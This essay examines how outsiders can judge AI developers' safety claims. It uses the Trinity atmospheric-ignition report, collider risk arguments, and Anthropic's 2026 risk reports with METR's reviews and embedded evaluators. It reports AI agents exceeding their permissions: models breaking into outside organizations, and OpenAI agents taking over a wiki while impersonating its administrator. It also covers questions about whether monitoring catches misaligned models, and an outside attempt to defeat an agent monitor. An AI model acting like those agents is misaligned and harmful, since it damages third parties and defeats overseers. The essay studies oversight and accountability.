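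The report compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but hot electrons radiate energy, most of which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the losses were always greater. The margin was smallest at extremely high temperatures, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. A fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tonnes of material with perfect efficiency to heat enough air to such a temperature.

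The report's summary concludes that a chain reaction in air is impossible, but the body leaves open a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. The last paragraph, written after three atomic bombs had exploded, calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks good experimental support.

"Three in a million" comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account in 1976, saying that the reaction was impossible and nobody had calculated such odds. LA-602 partly supports him, because it gives a ratio of energy losses to gains rather than a probability. Compton may have chosen the figure as a limit, or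 Buck may have misunderstood him. If it was a limit, it was a moral judgement of the kind Rudner described. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, it would have meant accepting roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Few people outside the project could have objected. Robert Serber, another physicist at the Berkeley meeting, recalled that the worry about igniting the atmosphere got into a document sent to Washington, where officials kept asking about it. Just before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets from colleagues on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. People living near the site got no warning, even of radioactive fallout, a much more likely danger. Afterwards the authorities announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

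### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation may show that a disaster is almost impossible, but the calculation itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report usually gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 0.000000001 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a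 flawed argument, so the total would barely change if the report gave one in a trillion instead.

Under the same assumptions, the risk at Los Alamos would have exceeded the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Suppose an argument rules out a disaster if it is sound, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk of disaster given a flaw is 1%, the total risk is one in 100,000, about three times that limit.

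A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

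Particle physicists have had to make similar arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter too. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained an error.

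The argument had a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. But by then the collider had been running for five years based on the flawed argument.

The 2008 safety study of black holes at the larger collider near Geneva was better designed, because each of its arguments covered the possible failure of the one before it. The first was that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, a black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have become trapped inside the earth long ago. If that was wrong too, a dangerous kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

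*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, though one mentioned odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a number means little if there is any real chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was. By Clifford's standard, the collider's years of safe operation since then don't show that the evidence in 2008 was good enough.

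One weakness of this method is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if an argument is flawed, so a frightened critic could choose a high figure. Ord and colleagues admit that the estimate is very difficult. They also answer the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They argue that there is no plausible way for either dropping the pencil or not dropping it to destroy the world, so both are equally likely to do so.

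The formula also matters much more for reassurances than for warnings. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed hardly changes the figure, even if the risk in that case would be 50%. Participants who tell the public not to worry therefore have to check their arguments more thoroughly than those who warn of danger.

### What a participant owes

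A participant who could cause great harm should look for evidence against their own view before acting on it. Ord and colleagues suggest appointing one team to assess the risk as objectively as it can and another to argue that the danger is real, and having the teams repeatedly criticize each other. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing predictions about smaller accidents. A company that thinks its AI systems are well contained should expect few minor escapes and become less confident if it finds several.

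Someone without a stake in the answer should also check the assessment. In the example above, suppose that a second argument also puts the risk at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk drops from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But if an error that misled the first assessor has a 10% chance of misleading the second too, the total risk is about one in a million. Assessors who share an employer, a method or a financial interest are likely to share mistakes.

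Participants should publish the basis of an estimate because outsiders need to see an argument to judge how likely it is to be wrong. They should also warn the people exposed to the danger, who may be able to protect themselves. Families near the Trinity site could have left for a few days or kept their children indoors. People who don't know that a risk exists also can't tell whether it meets Hansson's condition that the system producing it works to their advantage.

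Participants sometimes have good reasons to keep information secret. Los Alamos could hardly have published its calculations during the war, and a company that finds its model can help design a virus shouldn't publish the instructions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training.

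A need for secrecy can limit whom a participant tells, but it never excuses a failure to investigate. It also rarely justifies withholding everything. A company can say that a model failed a biological weapons test without explaining how, and it can admit that it has withheld information. If even this limited disclosure is dangerous, the company can still tell the responsible officials.

Trade secrets are harder to judge in a race. A company that reveals how it trains its models may help rivals speed up, which would add to the danger. But the company also profits from keeping its methods secret, and it can cite the danger of helping rivals as a reason to withhold embarrassing facts. Anthropic's stated rule for its report on the sabotage risks of its model Claude Opus 4.6 was to remove text that would increase misuse, and commercially sensitive text where the public benefit didn't justify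 publishing it. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic applies it to itself. Someone without a stake should see what the company removed and be free to say whether the removal was justified. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows why the basis of an estimate matters. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research as "very low", mainly because Anthropic didn't think Claude Opus 4.6 could replace even an entry-level researcher. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that the company relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff members for this judgment.

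METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with Anthropic's survey. Participants were asked how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but the lowest answer they could choose was "less than 50%", which can't show that a catastrophic risk is very low. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them but not with those who had chosen the lowest. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was probably right but hadn't shown it, much as Clifford's shipowner lacked good evidence that his ship was safe even if it was sound.

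Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, contains a more serious admission. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so nobody was reviewing those conversations.

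After finding the gap, Anthropic had another Claude model search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company then changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

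In Smith's terms, the unwitting act was publishing the February rating, and the benighting act was failing to check that the filters were running everywhere. Anthropic had built the filters because it thought the danger was serious, and such a check would be meant to find any unfiltered platform. Its ignorance therefore looks culpable, even though no harm seems to have followed. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure when it could probably have kept quiet.

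Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents had made it less certain. Raising the rating for that reason is consistent with the formula for flawed arguments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the higher rating but doubts the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a badly misaligned model. Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into outside organizations until it reviewed 141,006 old test runs, which it did because of trouble at OpenAI.

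The August report also changed the threshold for AI that helps people create new biological weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" them, while the new one covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but it also alters how much danger the company will accept before taking further precautions, and that judgement needs a moral defence.

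Outside checking was incomplete when the report appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded an external review but hadn't. Anthropic did have one of its own models review the draft, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that the company had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version. Publishing this criticism was useful, but a review by the company's own model isn't independent.

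In METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR much more private information for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

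Outsiders must take METR's reasoning about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research partly on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing.

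Anthropic's record on telling those affected is also mixed. It says it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, which is a good use of disclosure in a race. But the public learned about the missing filters four months after Anthropic fixed them. In a follow-up letter, the office of Representative Greg Casar complained that the company hadn't fully answered questions about its security incidents, including whether it could now confirm that the three break-ins were the only ones and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. If someone had, Anthropic would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

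## Deciding how far to believe a participant's warning

Representative Casar's office had to rely on Anthropic's own answers about its security incidents, and most people who hear an AI executive's warning can't even send the company questions. The executive has seen test results that these listeners haven't, which is a reason to listen. But the executive's money and reputation also depend on how listeners react.

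### Why a motive matters without refuting anything

A man who sells burglar alarms tells you that thieves broke into three houses on your street last month. He gains if you believe him, but that doesn't affect whether the break-ins happened. If you can ask the neighbours, you can ignore his motive. It matters only while you are relying on his word, because he might have told you the same thing if there had been no break-ins.

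In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume wrote that we have reason to suspect witnesses who have an interest in what they affirm. Such an interest weakens their testimony as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the testimony is false. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) apply this point to AI. Much of the public debate is between people who think AI may kill everyone and people who think AI bosses are fooling the public, but Samrat X and Sharma point out that both groups could be right.

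An outsider needs to estimate how much more likely the warning would be if the risk were high than if it were low. Suppose, using invented figures, that the outsider is 30% confident that the risk is high, which is odds of 3 to 7. If an insider is twice as likely to give a warning when the risk is high, hearing one doubles the odds to 6 to 7 and raises the outsider's confidence to 6/13, or 46%. If the warning goes against the speaker's interests and is ten times as likely when the risk is high, the odds become 30 to 7 and the outsider's confidence rises to 30/37, or 81%.

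| The insider | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Your belief after a warning | Your belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would warn whatever the risk | 100% | 100% | 30% | – |
| Pays little for warning | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Pays a lot for warning | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

In the first row, the warning carries no information, so your belief stays at 30%. It would fall only if insiders warned more often when the risk was low than when it was high. That could happen if companies with weak products talked up the danger to seem impressive, but a critic who treats a warning as a sign of safety would have to show that something like this is happening.

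The last column shows that silence is more reassuring from someone who had little to lose by warning than from someone who had a lot to lose, because fear of that loss might explain the second person's silence.

A warning's drawbacks for the speaker make it more credible only if they would have deterred the speaker more when the risk was low. An executive who enjoys attention enough to ignore those drawbacks would warn whether the risk was high or low. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of speaker they are hearing. If there is an even chance that the speaker belongs in the first row instead of the third, the warning is 75% likely when the risk is high and 52.5% likely when it is low, so your belief rises only to 38%. Even a 10% chance that the speaker belongs in the first row would limit it to 62%.

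If ignoring a real danger would be nine times as bad as overreacting to a false one, officials should act at any probability above 10% rather than wait for 81%. On those figures, they should have acted before the executive spoke, so arguing about the executive's sincerity is a waste of time.

### When many insiders agree

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is high, and then five insiders warn about it. If each insider is twice as likely to warn when the risk is high as when it is low, and they warn independently, the odds double five times, from 3:7 to 96:7, and the reader's belief rises to 93%. If four of them are only repeating the first, the odds double once and belief rises to 46%.

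Most real cases fall in between. People in one industry read the same papers and go to the same parties, so once one of them has given a warning, the others may be likely to join in whatever the facts are. Suppose that each of the other four is 90% likely to join in if the risk is high and 80% likely if it is low. Each extra warning multiplies the odds that the risk is high by only 1.125, and all five together bring belief that it is high to 58%.

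In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that followers who would believe whatever a guru said add no evidence beyond the guru's own testimony, however many of them there are. Their agreement is further evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the guru been wrong.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September essay soon after it appeared. They had read it first, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent findings. It still adds some credibility, because competitors would normally be glad to say that Anthropic was exaggerating. But a slowdown that everyone joined might suit all the leading companies, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

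Numbers can spread in the same way. An Anthropic researcher who resigned that month put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. His remark sounds more like a comment on someone else's figure than a separate calculation, so counting it as a second estimate would overstate the evidence.

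### The charges against AI executives

The simplest charge against a participant's warning is that it is hype, because saying a system might take over the internet also advertises it as a powerful product.

Others concern market position. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source (models that anyone can download and run) and for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

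*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. Karpf has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, and believes that Amodei means what he says. But Karpf argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf thinks that Anthropic will revise Amodei's proposals when they get in its way, and that they all benefit the company. For example, Amodei wants governments to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is the charge of regulatory capture, and it could be true even if no one is lying.

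The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, has republished part of an older *Nature* editorial that makes a different complaint. According to the editorial, talk of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Such talk also draws attention away from present dangers, such as the arms race in AI-powered weapons. The institute's director, Amba Kak, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

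These charges lead to different predictions. If the aim is regulatory capture, warnings should lead to rules that suit the company, whereas according to the *Nature* editorial they should help keep rules away. Either could be true of a given company at a given time, but a critic who counts both strict rules and weak ones as proof of bad faith isn't testing either charge. It is more useful to look at which laws a company supports and whether they would restrict the company itself. After Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with a power to block unsafe ones. A leading company would be among the first to have a model blocked, so her proposal is hard to explain as pure self-interest. But large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small one.

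Karpf and Palihapitiya mostly address Amodei's remedy. Karpf objects that the industry would end up regulating itself, but agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. Their focus on the remedy seems right, because one danger usually has many possible remedies, and an executive can easily choose one that favours their own firm without saying anything false about the danger. Outsiders can reasonably trust Amodei's account of what AI agents have done more than his view of who should supervise them.

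The complaint about present dangers is about how much attention a warning gets, not whether it is true. A correct warning can still take up more than its share of newspaper space and officials' time. That is a good reason to hear from people other than executives, including those AI already harms, but it doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe.

### Warnings that hurt the speaker

American courts may admit a second-hand statement from someone who can't testify if it was so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Defenders of AI executives can use the same reasoning.

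The best-known example is Amodei's January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company" but named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He wrote that the companies could use their products to brainwash their huge numbers of users, and that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

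This counts in Amodei's favour, because a company that only wanted favourable rules would have little reason to suggest itself as a target for regulation. But the warning covered his competitors too, and he could expect some credit for candour. The warning probably belongs nearer the second row of the table than the third.

Anthropic has also repeated its warnings to investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This weakens the suspicion that the company frightens the public while telling investors something else. But the warning is poor evidence of how large the risk is, because companies list possible disasters in prospectuses partly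 to protect themselves from lawsuits, and would include a remote one as readily as a likely one.

Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delay can be expensive, but Basu adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it had another way to raise money. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, and outsiders would find this claim more persuasive if they could check the amounts.

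Specific admissions deserve more weight than general statements about humanity's future. When Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors, it gave critics and competitors an example they could use against Anthropic alone. A company has little to gain from inventing such a failure. General statements expose a company to much less criticism and are harder to prove wrong.

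### Reassurances need the same scrutiny

People who doubt a warning because the speaker profits from it should be equally doubtful when someone who profits from AI says all is well. In his January essay, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very hard to restrain. Axios takes this to mean that the industry's leaders will be tempted to play down the risk and hide bad test results.

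On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others use, said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Huang would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true, so the remark belongs in the first row of the table. Basu summarizes the agreement's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If that summary is fair, the companies have agreed to project optimism, so their optimism is weaker evidence than it was before they signed.

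Investors who would lose money in a slowdown have as clear a motive to dismiss Amodei's warning as Anthropic has to make proposals that suit it. Palihapitiya may be right about concentrated power, but not running an AI laboratory doesn't make him a neutral judge.

If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is high, a reassurance that is twice as likely when the risk is low as when it is high should lower that estimate to 18%. A reassurance that the speaker would give in any case should not change the estimate. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu mentions, people inside OpenAI raised safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers, and executives dismissed those concerns. So even when a company's executives are calm, others inside it may not be.

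A company can also reassure people by how it words a true statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version put the central estimate just below two, and said this was more likely too high than too low but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was arguably accurate, but it made an estimate close to two sound well below it.

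A participant's silence is the hardest kind of reassurance to judge. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. They imitated the administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. Anyone who took the lack of news during those months as a good sign was mistaken.

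### Letting someone else do the observing

Outsiders can get the facts from people who either don't build the technology or don't choose what to report, rather than guess how far an executive's interests have distorted a warning. This addresses the problem, that the same party both observes and causes the risk, more directly than adjusting the odds.

Reporting rules work by taking away companies' choice about whether to disclose incidents. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company had a serious incident last year, and that companies never report incidents that didn't happen. If companies volunteer only 20% of serious incidents, hearing nothing lowers the chance to 26%. If a law with real penalties makes them report 90%, hearing nothing lowers it to 4%. The rule makes silence better evidence that nothing happened, and it also protects an honest company from looking worse than a secretive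 one.

Independent investigators examine incidents after they happen. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. A month later, its president, Chris Painter, testified on the subject to a US Senate subcommittee, saying that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

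Embedded evaluators are meant to see problems earlier. In Amodei's September proposal, they would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

An observer whose work nobody can check is not much more credible than an executive with a stake in the outcome. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a White House scheme for testing frontier models will keep secret its criteria and the names of the companies it covers and the "trusted partners" involved. The public would then have to take the government's word as well as the companies'.

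### What companies have adopted since September 2026

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, which is a better guide to what happens when a company breaks it. Amodei told reporters the agreement was only "a start".

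Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. On 15 October, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

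One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Updates* dates the results to 22 October and says the pair found several new weaknesses. This was real outside scrutiny, but much narrower than a permanent team with an employee's access could provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which Google and Meta took part with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they had given METR access before they signed anything.

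In November, Amodei proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments and audits. This partly answers Karpf, who had objected that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines.

### How evaluators can lose their independence

**Access.** A company that lets evaluators in can usually ask them to leave. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and six people can read only a small part of what a large AI company produces.

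Anthropic can also require METR to remove non-public information from its reports, as it did with the November assessment of how AI is speeding up the company's research. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. But they can't interpret the hidden evidence for themselves, and METR says much of it had more than one plausible reading.

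Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sets a higher standard. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, which would also expose any evaluator who was too friendly to its host. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

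**Pay and personal ties.** Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models, which would be inconvenient to lose.

Karpf worries more about salaries. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. METR can probably pay more than that, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but evaluators who hope for a job at Anthropic may still hesitate to embarrass it.

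Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. The comparison fits METR poorly because Enron paid Andersen large fees for consulting as well as auditing. It is fairer to ask whether the comparison fits Accenture, and outsiders should want to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

Friendships may matter as much as money. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they mean its agreement with Anthropic is partly agreement within one culture, and should persuade outsiders less than the same verdict from strangers would.

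METR's disagreements with Anthropic, such as the one over the early warning threshold, are especially useful because an evaluator that sometimes contradicts its host is more believable when it agrees.

**Choice of assessor.** Suppose a company hires three honest assessors, each with a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the company can choose which report to publish, it has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of having a clean one to publish. Requiring companies to publish every assessment they commission would remove most of the problem.

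*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, provides some evidence from industrial pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Working with the state regulator, the researchers changed this for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

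The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the choice of auditor alone. Smoke from a chimney is also far easier to measure than the chance of losing control of an AI system. Nobody knows how to measure that chance, so a second team can't easily check the first team's estimate. But an AI law could copy the basic arrangement by having a regulator assign the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all the companies.

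## Choosing to stay, speak out, leave or slow down

Independent evaluators can give outsiders better evidence about a company, but the people inside it still have to decide how to act on what they know. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organization that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Umoh applied this to AI researchers and added that the heads of the companies must instead decide whether to slow down. They can do that alone or by agreement with rivals.

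| Option | What it can achieve | What it costs | Who can use it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object inside | A better decision, made with all the facts | Goodwill, perhaps promotion | Anyone, but mainly senior staff | Managers listen politely and carry on |
| Speak in public | Pressure from officials, customers and the press | Perhaps the job | People whose contracts and secrecy rules allow it | The warning is too vague to act on |
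| Leave | A credible warning and the loss of a rare skill | Salary, shares and access | Anyone who can afford to | Someone less careful takes the job |
| Slow alone | Some delay, and a test of whether rivals follow | Revenue and part of a lead | Executives and boards | Rivals overtake and nobody follows |
| Slow by agreement | The largest fall in risk | Long negotiations and intrusive inspection | Several companies, usually with governments | Someone cheats, or nobody goes first |

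### How exit and voice depend on each other

Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, so the railways received fewer complaints. An AI company can lose its critics in the same way, as OpenAI may have done when Amodei's group left.

But managers also listen more carefully to people who might leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days. The staff of a leading AI company can evidently reverse its biggest decisions, but they would probably find it harder to unite behind a delay that made their own shares less valuable.

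Petitions have sometimes worked when they asked for something specific. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse, losing little revenue for a company of its size. Other contractors carried on the work, so the protest had less effect on the Pentagon than on Google.

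Speaking out inside an organization can become a routine. Hirschman described how President Johnson's officials treated a few colleagues as resident doubters about the Vietnam War. They gave the doubters a hearing, felt better for it, and discounted objections they had heard many times before. A safety team can also end up being heard and discounted in this way.

Leaving has limits when an organization endangers everyone. Unlike a customer who switches brands of soap, a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman concluded that such people are choosing whether to speak out from inside or from outside. He also noticed that as an organization gets worse, its worried members have more reason to leave but find it harder, because they feel more strongly that they must stay to prevent a disaster.

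Some researchers speak out without leaving. A September 2025 essay, read on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025), argued that people who joined AI companies to work on safety, but would prefer a ban on AGI, should say so publicly. While working at Anthropic, but speaking only for himself, Carlsmith (2026) wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which discusses "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Speaking out is presumably easier for employees whose chief executive also wants to slow down.

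People who leave may have signed away their right to criticize the company. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. In a statement included in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said that its staff had never risked their vested shares by criticizing it, but that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. It said it was removing those terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

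### What the atomic scientists changed

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, tried several of these options. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions, because German scientists might use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the others followed. Szilard had more success in 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about how well graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite's suitability incorrectly and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Even a late and partial agreement may therefore have slowed the German project, though historians disagree about how much.

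In August 1939 Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter led to a committee and a first grant of only $6,000. The full project came after British physicists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical.

By the spring of 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent the use of the weapon he had asked for. That June he and six colleagues in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to someone senior once a bomb was nearly ready, and he took the report to Washington himself. Five days after the date on the report, a panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised that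 no demonstration was likely to end the war.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

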